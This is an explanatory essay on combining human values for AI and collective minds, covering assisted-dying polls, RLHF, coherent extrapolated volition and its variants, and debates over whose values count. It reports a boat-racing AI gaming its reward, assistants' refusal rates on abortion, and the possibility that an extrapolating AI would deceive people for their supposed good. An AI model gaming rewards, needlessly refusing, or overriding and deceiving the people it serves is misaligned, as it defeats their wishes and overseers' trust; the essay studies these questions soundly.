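# Combining Human Values in AI and in Collective Minds: Whose Values Count and What Becomes of the Individual

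## Two ways to make one agent out of many people

Value aggregation is the combining of several people's values or preferences into one ranking, goal or policy. Elections, markets and committees all do this. Two kinds of proposal go further and create an agent, something that has goals and acts on them. The first builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes its goals from a group of people, who may be a chosen few, a representative sample or all of humanity. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want after more thought. The second links human minds to one another or to machines until they share an agent or an identity. Both face the same problem, because people disagree and a single agent can do only one thing in each decision.

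### Two cases

Assisted dying is a good test for the first kind. At the end of August 2026, shortly before British MPs were due to vote on a bill to legalise it, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,133 people aged 16 to 75. According to LBC's *Third of public back assisted dying Bill*, 68% supported the principle that a doctor may prescribe life-ending medication to a consenting, terminally ill adult, and 16% opposed it. The majority was split over funding, with 34% of respondents wanting legalisation only if the state also put more money into end-of-life care and 30% wanting it even without the money.

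If millions of people with these views ask the same AI assistant whether the law should change, it can argue for the bill, argue against it, set out both sides or decline to answer. Each response will suit some users better than others. *MillStone* (2025), a test of the positions that language models take on contested issues, found an average of 98.9% in favour of medical aid in dying and 0.7% against. The poll and the test measure slightly different things, and the models tested are no longer new. Still, roughly one poll respondent in six opposed the principle, a position the models hardly ever took.

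Developers cannot avoid the choice by having their assistants decline to answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) recorded refusal rates on abortion of 7% for OpenAI's GPT, 92% for Anthropic's Claude and 100% for Google's Gemma, whereas GPT and Claude never refused on climate change. A decision or a side effect of training determined which topics each product treats as open questions. When the assistants did answer on abortion, their stance moved towards the user's, so two people could ask the same product the same question and get different advice.

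In an imaginary example of the second kind, a device connects the brains of two people, Ana and Ben, so that each feels the other's pain. Ben breaks his wrist, and Ana feels it too. He would rather put up with the pain than take a drug that clouds his thinking, but she would much rather he took it. Before the connection, the decision would have been Ben's, and Ana would only have sympathized. Now her stake in his medication is hard to tell apart from a stake in her own.

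### Choosing a goal and building it in

The alignment problem is the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) divide it into a technical problem and a normative problem. The technical problem is how to ensure that a system acts on an intended set of values. The normative problem is which values those should be. A developer who could make an assistant follow any rule on assisted dying exactly would have solved the technical problem for that topic but would still not know which rule to write.

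The two problems are connected. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, gives a system a numerical reward and adjusts it to collect as much reward as it can. This suits moral theories that tell us to maximise something, such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. Rights fit less well, since a right is a claim that a larger total does not override. A team that picks its training method first may therefore narrow its choice of values without noticing.

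Dale and Saad think the normative problem has had much less attention than the technical one, and a survey of the field supports them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% never defined or described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% named no specific group of humans whose values the system should follow. These figures need some care because the sample grew out of four well-known papers, three of them on training from human feedback, and later papers that cite those are likely to be about preferences. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. Still, the gap is probably too large for these two problems to explain.

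Human preferences may also not be the right target. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists, and that humanity's moral record gives little assurance that an AI faithful to human preferences would behave well. They add that the right target may depend on what a system can affect. A personal assistant whose actions affect only its owner can reasonably follow the owner's wishes, but a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not be subject to one person's whims. The assistant that millions consult about assisted dying falls between the two, since it answers each user privately but may shift a public debate.

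### What can be taken from a person

Philosophers of AI distinguish several things that everyday speech calls "values". Suppose a man with a terminal illness instructs the assistant to summarise the assisted dying bill. He keeps returning to the clauses on who would qualify, which suggests that he would prefer to have the option himself. His interests, meaning what is good for him, include relief from pain and time with his family, whether or not he asks about either. His values, meaning his beliefs about what ought to happen, may conflict with his preference. He may think the law should stay as it is because frail people would feel pressure to die. A designer who wants this man's contribution has to decide whether to collect his instructions, preferences, interests or values.

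Instructions are the easiest to collect but the hardest to combine, because there is no average of "summarise the bill" and "do not discuss it". A system that takes instructions from many people therefore needs rules for which instructions take precedence. Following instructions literally is also an unreliable way to do what a person meant. In one much-cited experiment, researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game, and it kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

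Much of the appeal of preferences is that they come as rankings, which can be counted. But many different sets of goals can fit the same observed behaviour, and people who have had little may have learned not to ask for more. Many preferences also concern how other people live, and a simple count gives a stranger's wish that the sick man should not have the option the same weight as his own wish to have it. A designer can try to correct for ignorance by asking what people would prefer if they had the facts and reasoned well. The designer must then defend that correction, and malice can survive full information. An assistant may also alter the preferences it is supposed to register. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured people's views on legalising euthanasia and physician-assisted dying after they interacted with assistants with a built-in moral outlook. The estimated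 effects on these views were small, and some were indistinguishable from zero, so the evidence that assistants can alter preferences is stronger than the evidence about how much they do.

A system could combine people's interests without a vote. Given a theory of what makes a life go well, it could try to work out how each person would fare under each law, including people who cannot speak for themselves. But it would have to weigh one patient's relief against another's safety, and it would be using the designer's theory of well-being. Values cover more than interests do, including concern for animals or for people not yet born. They are also hard to add up, because someone who believes that doctors must never help a patient to die does not treat that belief as a quantity to trade against others. It therefore makes more sense to look for principles that people can accept for their different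 reasons than to add up a total.

### Utility and the training of language models

Most formal work starts from preferences and turns them into utility, a number for how strongly a person favours an outcome. Suppose a voter likes legalisation with extra funding best, legalisation without it second, and the present law least. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described this way. But the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so her 0.7 and her neighbour's 0.7 may not represent equally strong feelings.

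Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the numbers leave out too much even for one person. A utility function assumes that a person can rank every pair of outcomes, but someone torn between mercy and the protection of the weak may have no way to weigh one against the other. People also form their preferences from reasons, which a number does not record. The voter who would accept the bill with more funding has told a pollster what would change her mind, and "0.7" leaves that out.

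The usual way to put human preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Human raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate scoring function, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which answers people will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

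Pooling raters' choices removes errors when raters differ because one of them misread an answer. But when they differ because one of them thinks assisted dying is wrong, there may be no shared judgement to recover. Halpern and colleagues argue that the single score then becomes a collective decision, and that the method obscures how it was reached. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences.

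### Hiveminds and two kinds of unity

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen argue that joining people directly into one agent could be good for those who merge. They distinguish two senses of "hivemind". In the broad sense, individual agents together form a further agent that has some moral significance. In the narrow sense, what might have been independent agents have dissolved into the collective, have no moral value of their own and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Two people are enough for either kind, and a close couple or a well-run team may already be a hivemind in the broad sense.

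Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two senses, only degrees. But their account contains two scales, one for how far the members have merged and one for how far moral importance has passed from the members to the whole. A group could be far along one scale but not the other. Ana and Ben might share every sensation for years and each still have a claim to decent treatment, and we can't tell whether they do from the strength of their connection.

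Merging varies along two axes, rational unity and phenomenological unity. Rational unity is the degree to which several people share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, so that the group reasons and acts as one. Companies can have a lot of it, and states usually have less because their citizens disagree so much. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which several people share the same conscious experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. Both kinds of unity depend on how much people share and for how long.

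Agreement and shared experience can occur separately. A company board can agree on a plan without sharing any sensations, while Ana and Ben are highly unified in one kind of experience but do not agree at all about the drug. Bodily closeness does not guarantee a common mind either. Danaher and Petersen cite the conjoined twins Chang and Eng Bunker, who had very different personalities. "The same experience" is also ambiguous. If a device copies a signal from Ben's brain into Ana's, the two might have separate but similar pains, or they might both have one and the same pain. Only the second is sharing in the strict sense, and an outside observer would have trouble telling which had happened.

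### Four questions for both

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) writes that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views must decide who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to aggregate them. He argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because a procedure for deciding who counts already needs participants. His example is women's suffrage, which men had to grant in the United States and elsewhere. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) similarly conclude that consulting the public moves the moral choices into the design of the consultation, where they are harder to see.

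People who want to merge face the same three decisions, plus a fourth. The first is whom to include. For the assistant, that might be its paid raters, its users, or everyone whose death the law could affect. For Ana and Ben, the answer looks simple until a third person asks to join and one of them objects. The second is what to take from each person. A rater gives a choice between two answers, whereas Ben gives a sensation and, with a better device, might also give his intentions. The third is how to combine what people give. RLHF turns many choices into a score, but Ana and Ben have no rule yet for days when only one of them wants the drug.

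The two methods also differ in what protection a dissenter has. A user who opposes assisted dying can ignore the assistant, or switch to another if one exists that has not learned from the same raters. Ben can protect himself by disconnecting, but this helps him little if Ana must agree to it. In a hivemind of the narrow kind, Ben would no longer exist as a separate person, so nobody could ask him what he wanted.

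## Working out what people would want on reflection

A poll on assisted dying records what people want given what they know at the time. Some respondents would answer differently after reading how such laws have worked abroad, or after noticing that their view came from one bad night in a hospital. To act on people's considered values rather than their first answers, an AI has to predict how they would change their minds. Under a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would do this for everyone now alive. Nobody has built such an AI, but researchers still explain their own proposals by contrasting them with CEV.

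### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him what he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is for box B because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

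Only one fact separates Fred's decision from his volition here. The gap is far larger if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and we ask him what the code of a powerful AI should look like. He would need years of education, he would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet ask, and his final views might depend on how those years went. But even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, so some of his present wishes still bear on the question.

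Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that works out a person's volition from facts about that person. For a person called Fred, the AI would take a model of his mind, add its own knowledge, and work out what the changed Fred would want. A programmer could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of the leaves, so whether the result reflects Fred's volition depends on which changes the procedure makes to him.

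### The directions of extrapolation

CEV makes four changes. The first, "knew more", corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes. The second, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. For example, Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it.

"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with conflicts within a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. The last change, "had grown up farther together", brings in other people, because nobody forms values alone. The AI would have to predict how people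 would influence one another over years spent together.

Each change has to start from something already in Fred. The AI needs some idea of wisdom before it can work out what a wiser Fred would want, and it has to take that idea from Fred. It can then repeat the step by letting a better-informed Fred revise that idea. Fred also helps decide which of his desires count, since the AI would ask whether he wants a desire included before asking what he wants overall.

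A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, names three core directions for extrapolating a single person's volition: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-knowledge with some extra self-control. It concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In Fred's case, the part that disapproves of hatred wins, and few readers will object. But the same method would make a man less compassionate if he wishes that other people's suffering moved him less.

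### Spread, muddle and distance

Three measures indicate how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, Fred would not want the banana if he got it, but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, as with the boxes. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he could not understand the volition at all.

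Yudkowsky describes these measures as ad hoc and gives them no units. He also thinks friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to the AI. In his view, a machine that warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it would not have helped him. Exempting the AI makes sense only if it predicts people far more reliably than a friend does and is not biased toward interfering.

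### Why agreement is harder to establish than to block

In this proposal, coherence means strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that have little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a mild, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Whether different people's extrapolated values would in fact agree is a separate question.

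Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out a narrow range of futures leaves people most of their options, while steering them into one takes most of their options away. Suppose the AI finds an 80% probability that our far-extrapolated selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

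The rule is sensible for paperclips but harder to apply to politics. Opponents of assisted dying can say a ban prevents deaths, and supporters can say legalisation prevents suffering. Which side is saying "no" depends on how narrow a range of futures each policy leaves, and the proposal gives no way to measure this.

### The shutdown clause and the last judge

When spread and muddle are too high, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. It would also stop if it found that it could not predict human moral judgements, or that people on reflection would not want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes.

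A shutdown clause covers only the failures that the AI can detect, but a dynamic could run exactly as designed and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky therefore considers a "Last Judge", one tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, go or stop, but may not edit the outcome. To limit the programmers' influence as well, he would allow them about three attempts at the whole design. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four.

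Good outcomes may also look terrible. A judge from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been appalled by interracial marriage. To be a safeguard without blocking moral progress, a judge would have to veto some of the outcomes that shock him but not others. Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether the design needs a judge at all to later theory. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to tamper with the result. But the judge would then have a strong reason to answer "go", because answering "stop" would kill him.

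### Why CEV is only an initial dynamic

CEV is meant as a starting procedure. Its first task is to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. So the programmers don't need to get everything right; they only need a procedure good enough to find a better one.

This led Yudkowsky, within the same essay, to move his rule about "yes" and "no" to a list of features that people might later choose. If every positive change needs broad agreement, so does any change to that requirement, and a poor first choice could last forever. The list also includes his suggestion that the AI set a few background rules that people can understand and leave the details of their lives alone. He expects people to want these protections, but the initial dynamic does not contain them.

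It would also be extremely hard to build. Arbital notes that even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden, and advises giving the first advanced AI a limited task instead of CEV. Extrapolation also raises a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed model of Fred might itself be a conscious person. Yudkowsky would rule out such models, but he worries that this could bias the predictions or prevent the extrapolation from starting.

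### Aggregation without extrapolation

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed leaving out most of the extrapolation and using each person's current set of goals and beliefs as input. He keeps goals and beliefs together because a goal's meaning depends on beliefs. For example, "protect patients" implies one policy to someone who trusts doctors' forecasts and another to someone who does not. A set may contain contradictions, and one person may hold several sets to different degrees.

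The output is a single set of goals and beliefs, found by optimisation. It should be logically consistent, compact (simple to state), similar on average to the sets in the population, and well supported by evidence. One way to write this is to choose the set G that maximises

w₁ · consistency(G) + w₂ · compactness(G) + w₃ · average similarity(G) + w₄ · evidence(G),

where the weights w₁ to w₄ fix how much each criterion matters. Goertzel does not commit himself to weights. His list of free parameters has six entries:

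- how to average the similarities, for instance with different powers p
- which model of computation to use in measuring compactness
- which system of logic to use in testing consistency
- how to trade the criteria off, by weights or by looking for a Pareto optimum, a set that nothing else beats on one criterion without doing worse on another
- how to measure evidence
- which optimisation algorithm to use

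A toy case illustrates the first of these. Carla, Dev and Ewa disagree only about how close to death a patient must be before asking for help to die. Carla would set the limit at 0 months, so that nobody qualifies. Dev would set it at 3 months and Ewa at 12. If every possible limit does equally well on consistency, compactness and evidence, only similarity matters. Dissimilarity here is the difference in months between a possible limit and the one a person would set. A p-th-power average raises each person's difference to the power p, takes the mean and then takes the p-th root. The larger p is, the more the biggest difference counts, and as p approaches infinity, only the biggest difference counts. The best limit is the one with the lowest average difference.

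| Limit | p = 1 | p = 2 | p very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | **4.00** | 5.48 | 9.00 |
| 5 months | 4.67 | **5.10** | 7.00 |
| 6 months | 5.00 | 5.20 | **6.00** |

The same three people get a limit of 3, 5 or 6 months, depending on p. If Ewa now asked for 24 months, the result would stay at 3 for p = 1 but rise to 12 for very large p. So p looks like a technical setting, but it affects how much a person with an unusual view can change the outcome. Goertzel considers it an advantage that such parameters are left open, and expects different groups to argue for different ones. He also suspects that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone specified it as precisely. That seems right, since Yudkowsky's essay contains no formula.

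Leaving out extrapolation also changes how bad desires are removed. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) imagine a man named Bob Jones who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to non-violence. CEV would discard the longing because it conflicts with his aspiration. Coherent Aggregated Volition would discard it because few people share it and it complicates the overall set. Coherent Aggregated Volition could therefore keep a hatred that most people shared, and might discard a rare but well-founded conviction. Goertzel admits that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. He suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective frame of mind, which would at least exclude those they show in fits of rage.

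### From averaging to blending

None of the three proposed a limit of five months. It does not address Carla's fear that frail patients will feel pressure to die, and it does not let Ewa plan as early as she wants. Goertzel had never intended a plain average, but readers took his proposal that way, so he and Pitt renamed it Coherent Blended Volition. A conceptual blend combines the essential elements of several views into a new whole. For example, a law might let patients register a request a year before their expected death, allow doctors to act on it only in the last three months, and give every patient an independent advocate to check for pressure. Each party must then agree that the blend keeps enough of their own view.

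In Goertzel and Pitt's proposal, people would work out for themselves what they want on reflection. The model is a method from Adam Kahane and Peter Senge's book *Solving Tough Problems*, in which opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. Goertzel and Pitt credit it with helping to end apartheid peacefully, and hope that internet tools could spread something like it across the world. The participants actually learn more and think for longer, so no machine has to predict what they would say if they did.

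Requiring consent is attractive, but it may leave the group without an answer. If Carla believes that doctors must never help a patient to die, no law that permits it contains the essence of her view, and the proposal does not settle what happens when she refuses. Goertzel and Pitt also suggest that an AI could moderate the discussions and summarise the positions, which would give it some power over the blend.

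### One person, several futures

Fred's contradictions can resolve in more than one way. He may grow gentler or more bitter depending on whom he meets and on small accidents in his own thinking. Goertzel points out that an AI that averaged all the possible future Freds would again have to choose a kind of average. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar point about humanity as a whole in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He argued that a prediction is a range of possible futures with probabilities, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across the range.

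Yudkowsky's answer is to keep the whole range, treat disagreement within it as spread, and leave options open where the possible futures diverge. Predictions about a population can also be firmer than predictions about one person. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would on reflection accept some proposal, without knowing how a particular person would vote. Arbital recommends similar caution with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends on how the circularity is explained, the helper can let them choose their own topping and just make sure that the pizza is not poisonous.

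This works well for poison, but it limits what extrapolation can decide. On assisted dying, many people could plausibly end up on either side, so the AI would have to leave the law to them. Hibbard also pointed out that if the extrapolation fails to converge and the AI shuts down, other developers can still build powerful AI by other methods. I don't think the shutdown clause answers this, because it protects people from only one project.

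Hibbard also objected that the proposal specifies no values to guide the AI while it learns, and that it assumes a "final" state of humanity. He preferred a continuing interaction between AI and people. The second objection is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky intended CEV to be replaced by whatever people chose next, and eventually by their direct votes. But he did expect the programmers to start the AI irrevocably at some point. Until direct voting began, people would influence it mainly through its predictions of what they would want.

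### The order of the arguments

Suppose Dev is deciding whether assisted dying should be legal. If he hears first about a patient who died in agony, and then about a widow whose children hinted that she was a burden, he may support legalisation and take the widow's story as a reason for safeguards. If he hears the stories in the other order, he may oppose legalisation and take the patient's story as a reason for better pain relief. Goertzel and Pitt cite the order of people's experiences as one reason why equally intelligent people differ in their ethics.

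Some experiments with PLN, a computer system for probabilistic reasoning, also suggest this. Goertzel started the system with inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one with another that fitted the rest better. The resulting beliefs were sometimes very far from the original ones, which he says can happen even when a consistent set lies close by. He reports no figures, and the system is not a person, but the experiments are a useful warning that a series of small improvements can produce a strange result.

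An AI could try several orders of the arguments and count any difference between the results as spread. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it would have to sample them, but a sample should reveal a strong effect. Goertzel instead proposes searching directly for a consistent set of beliefs near the person's present ones. This avoids wandering through a series of arguments, but it treats closeness to present beliefs as a merit, so it would have kept a slave-owner in 1800 near the beliefs he already had.

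### A stranger's wishes

If an AI extrapolates far enough from what Fred wants now, he might not recognise the version of himself whose wishes it is carrying out. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that CEV treats a hypothetical, idealised state as a truer reflection of human values than the messy preferences people express now. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that there is little use in the idea of a hidden goal that AI must help humanity discover.

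Yudkowsky replies that the further an extrapolated self is from who we are now, the less weight its wishes should get, so future selves we can't understand could warn us more easily than they could direct us. He also denies that the result has any moral authority, and thinks that someone who disagrees with it has no duty to change their mind. This answers the objection that CEV's result is presented as our "true" values, but it is less comforting in practice, because the AI would act on the result whether or not it has moral authority.

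A commenter on Arbital recalls a darker version, which the philosopher David Sobel raised against theories that rely on an idealised adviser. A perfected Fred might find the ordinary Fred's life so poor compared with his own that he would recommend death. The commenter would give the adviser only knowledge and skills that Fred could acquire himself with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see Fred as misinformed rather than hopeless. This keeps the two recognisably related, but also limits the adviser's ability to see past Fred's errors.

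Another remedy is to rule out some results in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. A CEV agent would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, but an agent bound by these requirements would not. The paper argues that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. This is more convincing for accuracy than for honesty, since a lie sometimes serves a goal very well. Yudkowsky would also object that programmers who write in fixed principles substitute their own judgement for humanity's.

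### Fred and Susie

Goertzel retells the story of Fred and Steve with a wedding in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is so smart and sexy. But he believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being without lust. A look inside his mind shows that Susie reminds him of his mother. If that attraction were reduced, he would be disgusted with his earlier self. The reasoning that excluded the murder from Fred's volition also excludes the marriage.

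Many people who accept the verdict about Steve will reject the one about the wedding. Yudkowsky asks only whether killing Steve would help Fred, but it is hard to ignore the harm to Steve. The wedding has no victim, so it is the better test of the method. Goertzel's deeper objection is that growing out of illusions is part of being human. He thinks Fred should find out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way, and that an AI takes this chance from him if it decides the matter and arranges his world accordingly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly emphasizes people's flourishing throughout the making and use of AI, and does not assume that it leads to one coherent endpoint.

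An AI can predict that Fred will regret marrying Susie and still let him do it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to give humanity emergency help and a "breathing space to grow up", and he thinks it should not even show people its reasoning, in case they stop working things out for themselves. The AI would also extrapolate Fred's wish to make his own mistakes, so on this view he marries Susie and learns from the experience. But the initial dynamic does not guarantee this, because enough extrapolated people could want the AI to interfere. A rule that let the AI stop murders but not weddings would meet Goertzel's objection, but the programmers would have to write it in themselves, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.

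## Choosing whose values are counted

Even if an AI could work out exactly what Fred would want on reflection, its designers would still have to decide whether Fred's wishes count. The people or other beings whose values an AI takes as input are called its extrapolation base. The base could be everyone alive, a random sample, a distinguished group, the developers or a single ruler. Some philosophers would add animals, future people and digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

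Seth Baum calls the question of whose values are counted "standing". Designers can settle it by accident when they choose how to measure values. Questionnaires leave out babies, people with advanced dementia and cows. With brain scans, designers have to either leave out people who refuse or scan them against their will.

### Everyone alive

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including all living humans in CEV was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If the first team to finish can build in its own values, every other group has a reason to race or attack it, but who finishes first matters much less if every team would build the same thing. Even people who disagree deeply might accept this approach, since a believer who is sure her religion is true can expect better-informed people to accept it, and an atheist can expect them to reject it.

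Yudkowsky also thinks developers should act as they would want a hostile group to act. If al-Qaeda's programmers built the AI first, the rest of us would want them to consult all of humanity and not just the people they admire. He also expects including more people to help, because hatreds tend to cancel out while kind wishes add up. For example, two nations at war each want the other to lose, but both want their children to live. Still, he admits a real possibility that most of humanity would not be kind on reflection.

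If people are included to stop them fighting, as the argument from peace proposes, those who could fight hardest have the best claim to extra weight. Heads of state and employees of AI companies could demand more than an equal share, while a subsistence farmer has nothing to threaten anyone with. Equal inclusion therefore has to rest on fairness, whether or not it also keeps the peace.

### A base of Nobel laureates

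A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued for using the values of Nobel laureates, excluding Peace Prize winners, instead of everyone's. The contributor compared the two groups on six criteria, the first being how easily people could rally around each. All of humanity is the obvious choice, but the contributor thought laureates were a natural second, while choosing the programmers would seem arbitrary. One commenter replied that programmers who chose themselves would need secrecy rather than public support.

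Practicality is the best of the six arguments. An AI that serves everyone might need detailed scans of billions of brains before it starts. If it then shut itself down, the project would have upended society for nothing, and few people would agree to a second attempt. This supports counting the values of a small group, but it doesn't show that the group should be laureates. A few hundred people chosen by lottery would be just as easy to scan, and several commenters preferred that.

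On safety, the contributor expected people who dedicated their lives to science to be kinder after reflection than the average person, but conceded that a small group might fall under the influence of one leader or ideology. Commenters replied that laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which extrapolation would add to everyone anyway. The prizes do not test character, and they mostly reward Western academic work. People with similar backgrounds and unusually large egos could all go wrong in the same way.

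The contributor also feared that humanity's shared wishes might be crude and lead to a future full of beings that feel constant pleasure and do nothing else. Laureates would add a love of understanding that the whole population's wishes might outweigh. They would also disagree less, so the AI would be more likely to reach a result. But using only one person's values would avoid disagreement altogether, and agreement among people chosen for being alike is weak evidence that anyone else would agree.

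The last criterion is fairness. The contributor thought excluding people mattered very little compared with the stakes for everyone's future, and noted that the laureates might later extend the base to all of humanity. The contributor was also happy to judge that a group chosen by al-Qaeda would be worse than humanity as a whole and that laureates would be better. A commenter objected that programmers are ignorant about parts of their own morality, and could be as sure of their choice as al-Qaeda is and also be wrong. A lottery has most of the practical advantages of a selective base and doesn't require anyone to claim to know who is wise.

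### The case for a single ruler

In April 2026 a dispute began on LessWrong about the smallest possible base, a single person. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that the extrapolated values of Russia's president would probably lead to a good future, compared with human extinction or a future shaped by inhuman values. He does not think that all minds become good as they grow wiser, and he would still prefer a broad base to Putin alone.

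Habryka mainly argues that rulers' actions reflect what they must do to keep power, not only what they want. An autocrat who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. If his position were completely secure, he could stop. Habryka supposes that Putin loves admiration, but sees no reason why the admirers would have to suffer. He also thinks the climb to power selects mostly for competence, so rulers are probably only somewhat more malicious than other people.

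Suffering might also arise as a by-product, as it does on factory farms. Habryka expects extreme efficiency to remove it, because the most efficient way to produce beef would be to grow muscle and fat without a cow that could feel anything. He considers revenge a more serious risk. A ruler who hates one man could torture him forever, but to outweigh all the good in a vast future, the ruler would have to keep creating new victims, perhaps trillions of copies of that man. Habryka thinks very few people would want that.

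The argument applies to the race to build powerful AI. Some people would rather have the United States hurry than risk a future aligned with Xi Jinping's values. Habryka replies that it is much better for someone to win than for no one to win, and that hurrying makes it more likely that no one will. He still would not hand the future to whoever takes the greatest risks to build powerful AI first, since that would reward recklessness.

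### Cruelty, selfishness and refusal to reflect

One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that some want a hated group to exist so that it can suffer. A selfish ruler might also save the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy, rather than fill the universe with happy people. Habryka's point about scale would then fail, because the good part of this future would be as small as the cruel part. Ruthenis thought that Putin controlling a very powerful AI would be worse than extinction.

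Habryka answered that people rarely keep such wishes on reflection, and put the chance that Putin actively values torture at around 3%. Another commenter thought he had misunderstood hatred, because a man who hates Bob enough may realise that honest reflection would lead him to let Bob go, and then make sure he never reflects that way. The same commenter pointed out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea grew more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. This is only limited evidence against Habryka, because even those rulers had to worry about coups.

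Putin might also never reflect. He could use an obedient AI to become healthier and smarter without questioning his values, or have it lock those values in. Habryka finds it hard to imagine this lasting for centuries, since a man who values intelligence and information would have to work at staying the same. But he agrees that in most of the ways Putin might gain such power, events would go much less thoughtfully than in his scenario. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about a dictator who simply gives an AI orders.

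### From one person to a group

The reply post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (May 2026) imagines Hitler with godlike knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, and he gives up his antisemitism. If he gains the self-control first, he may make his hatred permanent before he learns anything. An AI that only predicts his development could count the difference between these outcomes as spread, but if Hitler actually changed himself, the changes would happen in only one order.

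The post guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would value the suffering of others even after reflection, and that the share is higher among the powerful. Commenters guessed lower. One thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale. Another estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the risk is about 10% for someone who seizes supreme power. The same commenter looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure and judged about half of them pretty good. These are all impressions, and nobody has data on what people want after the kind of reflection CEV describes.

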